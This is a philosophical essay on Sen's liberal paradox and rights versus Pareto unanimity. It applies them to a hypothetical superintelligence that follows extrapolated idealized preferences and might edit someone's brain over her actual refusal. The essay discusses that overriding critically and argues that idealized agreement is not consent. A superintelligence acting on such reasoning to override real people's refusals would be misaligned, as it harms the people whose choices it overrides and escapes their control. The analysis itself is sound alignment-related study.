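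The strong form works because, if everyone's preferences meet it, a move to a socially better state never makes anyone's own affairs worse in their own eyes. When someone uses a right, her own affairs improve in her eyes and nobody else's change. When everyone prefers the new state, nobody's own affairs get worse, because a person whose affairs got worse would have preferred to stay. A cycle returns to its starting state, so it would have to undo every improvement along the way. Since no move can do that, a cycle cannot include the use of a right. It would then consist only of unanimous preferences, which is impossible because no one's own ranking contains a cycle.

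Under the payoffs used for Ann, her preference is self-supporting if she values her own temper more than everyone else's edits combined. The table shows the results of both tests for several cases.

| Case | Meddlesome? | Self-supporting? | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gains 1 from keeping their temper and 3 from the other's edit | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, but the other's edit is worth 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
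| 1,001 people, each gaining 0.003 from every other person's edit | No | No | Yes |
| Each gains 1 from their own edit and 3 from the other's | Yes | No | No |

In the last case, described earlier, Ann and Ben come to welcome their own edits, so reflection can remove the conflict without making people less meddlesome.

*Alternative libertarian claims and Sen's paradox* (Krüger and Gaertner, 1983) compares its approach with Gibbard's rule for waiving rights. Under Gibbard's rule, Ben can make Ann's right lapse by lying about his preferences. He cannot do this if her right depends on whether her preference is self-supporting, because only her own ranking determines that.

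Conditions like these are *domain restrictions*, which replace unrestricted domain with a narrower set of profiles for which the rule has to work. In 1977, Breyer combined such restrictions with rights over whole issues, such as the colour of one's walls, instead of single pairs of states. The economist Peter Hammond gives a stronger condition. According to a 1995 abstract on the University of Warwick's page *Social Choice with Individual and Group Rights*, with rare exceptions, people can have all their rights respected only if each is indifferent to how others use theirs. This condition applies whether or not the rule also follows unanimous preferences.

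In a large society where everyone has only opt-out rights, one person who doesn't care how others live is enough to prevent Sen's conflict. Suppose Cara cares only about her own temper. She can share a strict unanimous preference only if it improves her temper, and nobody else's refusal can make her temper worse again. No cycle can then include a unanimous preference, and refusals alone never form a cycle. Suzumura and Suga proved a related result for rights that people can waive. Among billions of idealized people, the conflict with strict unanimity can therefore arise only if every one of them cares how somebody else lives. But a superintelligence that acted on strong agreement, as Yudkowsky proposes, would not need Cara to agree.

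### Why reflection might make people less meddlesome

Many meddlesome preferences depend on mistakes. Suppose Prude learned that his fear about Lewd's behaviour was unfounded, and came to prefer Lewd reading the book to reading it himself. The two men would no longer agree that Prude should be the reader, and the rule could give the book to Lewd. Correcting Prude's mistake would be enough, even if Lewd still thought that Prude needed the education.

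Other meddlesome preferences come from feelings that people would disown, like the bitterness of the campaigner against green shoes. A person who imagined other people's lives more accurately might also understand their choices.

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2004) describes two attitudes that reflection might encourage. It models groups that accept or reject connected statements, with some members having the final say over particular ones. Suppose Ann has the final say over "Ann should stay hot-tempered" and accepts it, and Ben does the same with "Ben should stay hot-tempered". Each also thinks the other should be calmer, so both accept that they should not both stay hot-tempered. The group cannot consistently accept all three statements, even though Ann's and Ben's own opinions are each consistent.

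Dietrich and List show that such a conflict does not arise if people are tolerant or empathetic about each other's rights. A tolerant Ben has no opinion about Ann's temper. He thinks he should keep his own, so believing that one of them should change would commit him to the view that Ann should. He therefore cannot believe it. An empathetic Ben adopts Ann's opinion about her temper, so he cannot believe it either. In both cases, Ann and Ben no longer agree that they should not both keep their tempers.

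*J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) discusses Mill's idea that society should permit more than the changes everyone prefers, and gives conditions under which his principle and unanimity still agree. In the paper, people's preferences are based on interests, and a *nonpaternalistic* person's preferences fit her own interest and the preferences of others. A nonpaternalistic Ben would not want Ann to be calmer for her own good if she disagreed. He could still want it for his own good, because he lives next door to her.

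### Why the preferences might survive

Ben's wish for quiet evenings need not involve any mistake or hatred, and more information could strengthen it. He might learn, for example, that the sleep he loses to Ann's quarrels is damaging his heart. Suppose he had previously valued her edit at only 0.5, while Ann had always valued his at 3. If this information raised his figure to 3, it would create a conflict that their actual preferences did not contain.

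Reflection can end the unanimous preference for "both edited" over "neither" without removing Ben's concern completely. If he still values his own temper at 1, he will prefer "neither" once his gain from Ann's edit falls below 1. Unanimity then fails even if Ann still values his edit at 3. But the reduction must be larger in a larger society. With 1,001 people, a person stops preferring that everyone accept only when each neighbour's edit is worth less than 0.001 to them. With eight billion people, the limit is about one eight-billionth.

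Moral views raise a different difficulty, because correcting people's mistakes will not end a moral disagreement if neither side is mistaken. A vegetarian may know every relevant fact about farming and nutrition and still think that her neighbours should not eat meat. Seeing how the animals live might strengthen her view. Her neighbours may consider their dinner private, but she does not, because it also concerns the animals. Cederborg's fanatics would be an extreme case, if anyone could hold their views after ideal reflection.

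More information may also make tolerance harder. People often have no opinion about how a stranger should live because they know too little about the stranger's life. An idealized person would know far more and might form many opinions she does not have now. She would then need another reason to leave the stranger alone, such as the belief that people should make their own mistakes.

Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox* (2020) calls it utopian to think that people can be persuaded not to care what others do. It argues that many social problems exist because some people want to do what others consider bad, such as having sex with the "wrong" person or organising politically in the "wrong" way. This is good evidence about people as they are but weaker evidence about idealized people, since past attempts at persuasion never gave anyone full information or unlimited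 time to think.

The same article describes a 2019 proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can still clash with the Pareto principle when people are allowed to describe and understand the same events differently. Some had hoped that allowing for such differences would lessen Sen's conflict. Given Chung's result, Ann and Ben would not avoid the conflict merely because she sees her temper as honesty and he sees it as aggression.

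### Experiments on overriding other people's choices

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied when people interfere with choices that do not affect them. Some participants, called Choice Architects, decided which options other participants, called Choosers, could have. The options were sets of payments at different dates. Choice Architects frequently removed options that paid less but sooner, even when they could give advice instead, and they believed that this benefited the Choosers.

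Choice Architects removed impatient options even when all the payments lay in the future. Those interventions are therefore not explained by the common argument for such restrictions, that people find immediate money too tempting.

An earlier version of the paper, *Projective Paternalism* (2019), sets out three possible motives. A Choice Architect might be a well-informed planner who does what is best for the Chooser. She might remove options that she wishes she could resist herself, assuming the Chooser has the same weakness. Or she might want the Chooser to live up to her own ideals. The third motive explained the interventions best. Participants' choices in the laboratory also predicted whether they supported actual paternalistic policies.

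This finding makes it less likely that reflection would remove all meddling. If people interfered mainly because they misjudged others' weaknesses, better information would give them less reason to do so. A person's ideals are closer than such mistakes to what she would endorse on reflection, so idealization might preserve or strengthen them. But the Choice Architects thought they were helping, and some might stop if they learned that a Chooser had good reasons for wanting the money early. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) reports experimental evidence on information and paternalism, and presents one of its results as a qualification to projective paternalism.

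People also differ in how willing they are to interfere. *Paternalism in Groups* (2023) summarizes earlier experiments, including work by Ambuehl and colleagues and Bartling and colleagues' US study *Free to fail?*, in which some participants fully respected other people's decisions and others were willing to intervene. If some people would still refuse to interfere after reflection, strict unanimity for overriding a private choice would be rare. Unlike Cara, who is indifferent, they might think a Chooser is making a mistake and still leave the decision alone, which would make them liberals in Sen's sense.

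*Paternalism in Groups* also describes a preregistered experiment on how groups settle such differences. In one part, Choice Architects decide how much impatience to accept from another participant. The experiment tests whether a group's decision reflects its members' separate wishes to intervene. This matters for CEV because its predictions are supposed to include people's influence on one another. If discussion makes groups more willing to interfere than their members were alone, idealizing each person separately would give the wrong answer.

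None of these experiments quite measures the preference that Sen's conflict requires, which is caring more about another person's choice than about one's own. Prude, for example, would read a book he dislikes to keep it from Lewd. A Choice Architect gives up nothing when she removes a stranger's options, so her decision does not show whether she has this preference. A closer test would ask participants whether they would give up an option they wanted for themselves to remove one from somebody else. Asking again after participants had received accurate information, met the people affected and discussed the matter would show whether deliberation changed their answers.

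Even that test would cover only a few hours of thinking by actual people. It could show which way information and discussion move them, and whether the effect grows with more of either. But people might at first become more tolerant and later develop new moral convictions, so the test could not show where ideal reflection would end. A sample of several thousand people also could not rule out an exception among billions.

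Restraint in ordinary life is also ambiguous evidence of what people want. Saari and Petron point out that when people deal with each other indefinitely, anyone who makes others much worse off can expect them to retaliate. If people care enough about the future, this threat can make them leave each other alone. Their restraint may then reflect fear, and a superintelligence that extrapolated their preferences might find that they still wanted to interfere.

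### Why favourable preferences may not be enough

If the designers had good evidence that idealized people would not be meddlesome, they might leave out any special protection for refusals, since nobody would want to override one. The political philosopher Christian List has an argument, based on the republican theory of freedom, against relying on people not to meddle.

On the republican view, which Philip Pettit defends, a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere with her at will, even if they never do. The slave of a kind master may do as she likes every day, but only because her master allows it. List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's minimal liberalism. It therefore conflicts with unrestricted domain and the weak Pareto principle in the same way.

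List also argues that republicans cannot easily escape the conflict by restricting the domain, because republican freedom has to hold however preferences might change. If Ann can stay quick-tempered only because nobody else happens to want her calmer, she depends on their goodwill just as the slave depends on the master's. A profile without meddlesome preferences avoids the conflict but does not make her free in the republican sense.

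A defender of CEV could reply that idealized preferences, unlike a master's moods, are the result of long reflection and so should be much harder to change. This reply is strongest if reflection reaches the same conclusions wherever it starts. If the result depends on which arguments people hear first, or on how the programmers define better information, Ann's freedom depends on those things too. She would also have no way to make the idealized people stay tolerant.

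Designers who reject the republican theory still have a practical reason to take List's point seriously, because they have to write the rule before they know what idealized people want. Even if they think there is a 95 percent chance that reflection removes meddlesome preferences, they need to decide what the superintelligence should do if it doesn't. A right to refuse would do no harm if nobody wanted to override it, but otherwise it could leave everyone worse off by their own idealized standards, a consequence that List thinks republicans have to confront.

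Agreement among idealized people also doesn't protect an actual person who refuses what her idealized self accepts. Even if everyone fully tolerated each other's idealized wishes, the actual Ann would still be refusing the edit that idealized Ann wants.

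## How much authority a unanimous idealized preference has

If idealized Ann and Ben both welcome the edits but the actual Ann refuses hers, the superintelligence has to decide how much their idealized agreement justifies. Unanimous agreement can seem like the best reason a group could have to act. Some scholars argue that any principle that can outweigh it must sometimes leave everyone worse off.

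### Why fairness can make everyone worse off

*Welfarism* is the view that only people's well-being matters in judging which state is better. Utilitarians, who add up well-being, are welfarists, and so are people who also care how equally it is shared. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, argue that anyone who accepts the weak Pareto principle must be a welfarist. They call any principle that gives weight to something other than well-being a "notion of fairness". Ann's right to refuse is a notion of fairness if the superintelligence respects it for its own sake.

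Their simpler argument concerns people in identical positions. If fairness favours one rule but another would produce more well-being, these people would all gain equally from the second rule, so following fairness makes them all worse off. Ann and Ben's original payoffs are an example, since honouring both refusals gives each of them 1 instead of 3.

The second argument also covers people in different positions. Kaplow and Shavell illustrate it with a rule that wrongdoers must compensate their victims, but it works equally well for Ann and Ben:

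1. Suppose each gains only 1 from the other's edit, instead of 3. "Both edited" and "neither" then give each of them 1.
2. If their refusals have any weight of their own, "neither" is better, because nobody loses by it and the superintelligence overrides nobody.
3. Now raise the gain from the other's edit to 1.01. "Both edited" gives each person 1.01, and "neither" still gives 1.
4. If the refusals have more than an infinitesimal weight, they must outweigh some gain of this kind. If 0.01 is too large, a smaller gain will do.
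5. "Neither" is therefore still better, although Ann and Ben both prefer "both edited". This violates the weak Pareto principle.

Sen's theorem requires two right-holders and a particular pattern of rankings, but this argument applies to any principle that gives weight to something besides welfare.

Kaplow and Shavell leave some room for rights. If Ann and Ben value being able to refuse, that value is part of their well-being and counts like any other. A principle of fairness can also help identify policies that make people better off, and teaching it can make people less opportunistic. But on their view, a refusal matters only because of its effects on people's well-being.

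### Chang's reply

Chang agrees with Sen that the source of a satisfaction can matter morally, but keeps the Pareto principle. In his view, principles of fairness exist to settle conflicts between people, and there is no conflict if everyone prefers the same state. A theory can therefore follow unanimous preferences first and apply fairness to the remaining choices.

With the original payoffs, Chang's approach lets Ann and Ben waive their refusals and both accept the edit. It can still protect Ann if the choice is between "neither" and "only Ann edited". Editing only Ann would raise the total payoff from 2 to 4, but she would lose 1 to satisfy Ben's wish about her and could object that this was unfair.

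Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a penny could change the basis of a judgment. On the view they question, Ann's claim to fairness is irrelevant if a reform benefits everybody, including her by one penny, but it may defeat the reform if the reform costs her a penny. Chang replies that the two cases differ in kind, because only the second makes one person bear a loss for the sake of others.

The disagreement then depends on two assumptions. The first is *continuity*, which step 4 uses. Chang's approach violates it, because the tiniest gain shared by everyone outweighs any amount of unfairness. Kaplow and Shavell doubt that anyone who took fairness seriously would accept this. Chang replies in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) that such a gain outweighs unfairness only because everyone would give up their claim to fair treatment in return for it. This is a good answer if they really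 would give it up.

The second assumption is a form of *independence*. Which of two states is better must not depend on whether a third is available. Kaplow and Shavell defend it with the case of Bill, the richest person in a society, and three possible regimes.

| Regime | Bill | Everyone else | Are rights violated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very rich | Close to starvation | No |
| B | One cent poorer than in A | Much better off than in A | Yes, one of Bill's, trivially |
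| C | Much poorer than in A | Better off than in A, worse off than in B | No |

They argue that Chang must prefer A to B because of Bill's right, B to C because everyone does, and C to A because C produces more welfare. These preferences form a cycle, as in Sen's theorem. Chang replies that no reasonable theory of fairness would entitle Bill to a regime in which everyone else starves. But he accepts that waivable rights violate independence, and thinks they should. Prude has a reason to waive his right only if Lewd could otherwise read the book, so whether Lewd can get the book is relevant to the choice between Prude reading it and no one reading it.

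That seems right for two men and a book, but it is risky when one party controls which options exist. Kaplow and Shavell warn that people might spend resources to make an option feasible just to change the result, even if nobody would ever choose that option. A superintelligence that ranked states in Chang's way could easily do this.

Chang later joined two economists, Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, in a further comment. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) concede part of the point in their reply, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. As many social choice theorists use the term, welfarism also requires the same formula for combining people's welfare in every possible society. Kaplow and Shavell agree that their result establishes this only with further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence. They still claim that within one society, with one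 set of preferences, giving weight to anything besides welfare will sometimes conflict with the Pareto principle. Ann's refusal raises a question within one society, so the concession does not help her much.

### Agreement based on different beliefs

Even someone who generally accepts the Pareto principle may doubt that every unanimous preference deserves respect. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls agreement *spurious* if people want the same thing for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. One group expects the bridge to end the country's old way of life, and welcomes that. The other loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring a little convenience without threatening it.

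Mongin argues that an outside observer who follows other people's preferences needs a reason for doing so. Two groups' shared preference for the bridge is not itself a reason, and the reasons the groups would give contradict each other. Their agreement therefore does not oblige the observer to build the bridge, but it does not count against building it either.

Agreement of this kind can arise whenever two people disagree about both what is likely and what is good. Suppose that, instead of having their earlier payoffs, Ann and Ben care only about whether their street becomes sociable or quiet. Ann gets 1 if it becomes sociable and 0 if it becomes quiet, and Ben gets the reverse. Without the edits, both think the two results are equally likely. Ann is 80 percent sure that the edits would make the street sociable, and Ben is 80 percent sure that they would make it quiet.

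| Choice and belief | Ann's expected payoff | Ben's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both edited, judged by each person's own belief | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both edited, if both know the chance of a sociable street is 70 percent | 0.7 | 0.3 |

At first Ann and Ben both want the edits, but Ben no longer wants them once they share an accurate belief. No other shared belief would restore the agreement, because if the chance of a sociable street is p, Ann expects p and Ben expects 1 − p, and these cannot both be more than 0.5. Accuracy also matters, because two people who share a mistake can agree on a choice that harms them both.

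Unanimous idealized preferences deserve more authority than unanimous actual ones, provided that idealization gives people shared and accurate beliefs. Careful reasoning alone does not guarantee such beliefs. Mongin assumes that the people who disagree are "ideally reflective", and even such people can assign different probabilities if they start from different assumptions and the evidence does not settle the matter.

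People also need to share what they know. Mongin shows this with an urn in which most of the balls are black and, say, 10 percent are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. If each draws a white ball, each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other did too, so both say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both answers can work out that each drew a white ball and that the number is even. The two people are wrong even though they agree and reason perfectly. A superintelligence that extrapolated each person separately could make the same mistake on a larger scale, but one that let idealized people learn from each other would avoid it.

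### Agreement based on different motives

People who share the same beliefs can still support the same option for conflicting reasons. In a second version of Mongin's example, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the old way of life destroyed but dislike the added comfort, because they expect comfortable people to demand more political power. The "sentimentalists" want the poor to be more comfortable but regret losing the old way of life. If each group values the result it wants at 3 and the other at −1, each gains 2 and supports the bridge. Mongin thinks an observer who also supports it must be siding with one group's reasons rather than following their agreement.

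Prude and Lewd both prefer that Prude, rather than Lewd, read the book, but they too have opposed motives. They can know everything about the book and its effects on them and still disagree about whether reading it is good.

Ann and Ben's original payoffs also have this pattern. Ann values Ben's edit at 3 and her own at −1, Ben values them the other way round, and each gains 2 if both go ahead. An ordinary sale has the same pattern, since the buyer wants the goods and regrets paying, while the seller wants the money and regrets losing the goods. Nobody thinks this makes their agreement worthless. Mongin's test therefore seems too strict unless it distinguishes conflicting interests from conflicting judgments about what is good. If Ann and Ben each want a quieter neighbor, an observer can accept that both are right about what would improve their own evenings. But the observer cannot accept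 both views if each believes that the other's temper is shameful and their own is admirable.

Mongin also separates the Pareto principle from a welfare principle that society should choose whatever makes everyone better off. He takes the welfare principle more seriously, because people do not always prefer what is good for them. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though quitting would be better for him. Kaplow and Shavell's argument is about well-being, and they assume that people fully understand how each situation affects them. Idealization makes this assumption more plausible, but fully informed people can still want to do things that do not benefit them, such as making a sacrifice for a friend.

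### Liberalism when people are uncertain

A recent result shows how closely people's beliefs must agree before a planner can respect them all. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who are unsure which probabilities are right. Each person gives every possible set of probabilities, p, a number c(p), which is 0 if she finds p most plausible and higher if she finds it less plausible. She considers plan f at least as good as plan g if, for every p,

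expected payoff of f + c(p) ≥ expected payoff of g

An implausible set of probabilities can therefore count against f only if f would be much worse than g under it.

Nakamura's *Standard Pareto* principle requires the planner to consider one option at least as good as another whenever everyone does. Suppose also that for each person there are two outcomes between which only that person has a preference. Nakamura proves that the planner's payoff must then be a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs, and that somebody's weight must be zero unless there is a set of probabilities that all of them find most plausible. If Ann finds only an 80 percent chance most plausible and Ben only 79 percent, the planner has to ignore one of them, even though they nearly agree.

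The paper also defines a condition called *Liberalism*. If everyone but Ann is indifferent between certain outcomes, such as the colours of her shirt, and she considers one plan for choosing among them at least as good as another, the planner must too. This condition covers everyone, whereas Sen required rights for only two people, but Sen's right-holders have the final say even when others object. Because Nakamura's condition applies only when nobody else cares, it follows from Standard Pareto and cannot conflict with it.

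Nakamura also considers two weaker forms of unanimity. *Constant Pareto* applies only to outcomes that are certain. *Dominance Pareto* applies if one person considers a plan at least as good as another and everyone else would find its outcome at least as good whatever happened, so only one person's beliefs matter. Liberalism and Constant Pareto together are equivalent to Dominance Pareto. A planner can satisfy all three, but can give everyone a positive weight only if they all share a most plausible belief, just as under Standard Pareto.

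This liberalism gives Ann little protection. It does not cover her temper, because Ben cares about it. It does cover her shirts, but a planner who gave her a weight of zero would still satisfy it by being indifferent to what she wore, and could then choose the shirt she disliked. The result supports giving idealized people shared beliefs, but it does not show that Sen's stronger rights are compatible with unanimity.

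### Better for everyone, and permitted

Even if a state would be better for everyone, it does not follow that somebody may bring it about over a person's refusal. A doctor may know that an operation would benefit a patient, the patient's family and everyone else, and still have no right to operate if the patient refuses. Chang quotes Mill's statement that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him, though Mill did not deny that compulsion could make someone happier.

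Something similar is true of Ben's preferences. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon wrote, in a passage that Chang quotes, that one can exclude a preference by holding that it has "no claim on us" without denying that satisfying it would be good for the person who has it. Ben can really gain 3 from a calmer neighbour without having any claim on Ann's brain.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument is about which state is better. Justifying an edit that Ann refuses also requires assuming that the superintelligence is permitted to bring about any better state. Even a welfarist can question that assumption. Chang notes that Kaplow and Shavell accept rights against a government as a way to constrain officials who cannot be trusted to promote welfare. The same reasoning supports a right to refuse a superintelligence whose goals or predictions are doubtful, though it would weaken as evidence of the system's reliability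 grew. If the right is a side constraint, as Nozick thought, it holds however reliable the system is.

If the actual Ann and Ben both want the edits, they can get them by waiving their rights. Chang's case for unanimity relies on this, but in the mixed case the actual Ann objects. Chang notes in a footnote that waivable rights guarantee the Pareto principle for the preferences people reveal through their choices, but not for their "true" preferences, because people may refuse a trade that their true preferences favour. A principle based on true preferences could even justify forcing the trade on them. Chang thinks anyone who objects to this should blame the use of true preferences, not the Pareto principle. That fits Ann's case, where the problem arises because the superintelligence treats her idealized preference as consent.

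Mongin's distinction between preferring and deciding also implies that the superintelligence cannot claim the authority of a unanimous decision. Citizens voting strategically may unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them privately rank last. Democratic principles make the result legitimate even though the voters' preferences were not unanimous. With idealized agreement, the preferences are unanimous but nobody has voted.

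Idealized agreement is still evidence, and it gives the superintelligence a good reason to offer Ann the edit and explain why she might come to want it. If a refusal should ever give way because enough is at stake, for example when it would lead to a million deaths, the size of the loss would justify the override rather than the agreement, since saving a million people would be just as urgent if one idealized person disagreed.

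### Doubts about the theorem's importance

The difference between what is better and what is permitted also supports some philosophers' doubts that Sen's theorem matters much to liberalism or to political philosophy. If society's ranking is about which states are better for people, the Pareto principle is plausible, but a liberal need not say that a state is better whenever it matches each person's private choices. If the ranking is about what a government may do, private choices are a plausible limit on it, but a liberal can deny that governments may do whatever everyone prefers. So a liberal can reject one of the two principles on either reading. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Chang quotes, denied that liberals hold the principle Sen attributed to them. He thought that liberalism protects people from unwanted interference and leaves them free to trade their rights.

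The economist Pedro Schwartz, once Sen's student, expresses a more practical scepticism in an Econlib column. He accepts that Sen's cycles can occur but thinks that property and markets stop them from causing conflict. If Lewd owns the only copy of the book, Prude can buy it before Lewd reads it and lock it away. This works for a single book if Prude can pay enough, but it works less well for the 1,001 neighbours, each of whom would rather let the others sign first. Property rights also do not settle whether the actual or the idealized Ann may sell.

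The sceptics are right that the theorem does not show liberalism to be inconsistent. The best reply is that an agent with the power to act needs one rule for choosing, even if its designers keep separate accounts of what is better and what is permitted. Sen's original conditions were about choice, and they show that this rule cannot always follow both accounts. The difficulty does not depend on Sen's definition of liberty, since it also arises for the republican freedom in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* and for rights defined as permitted actions.
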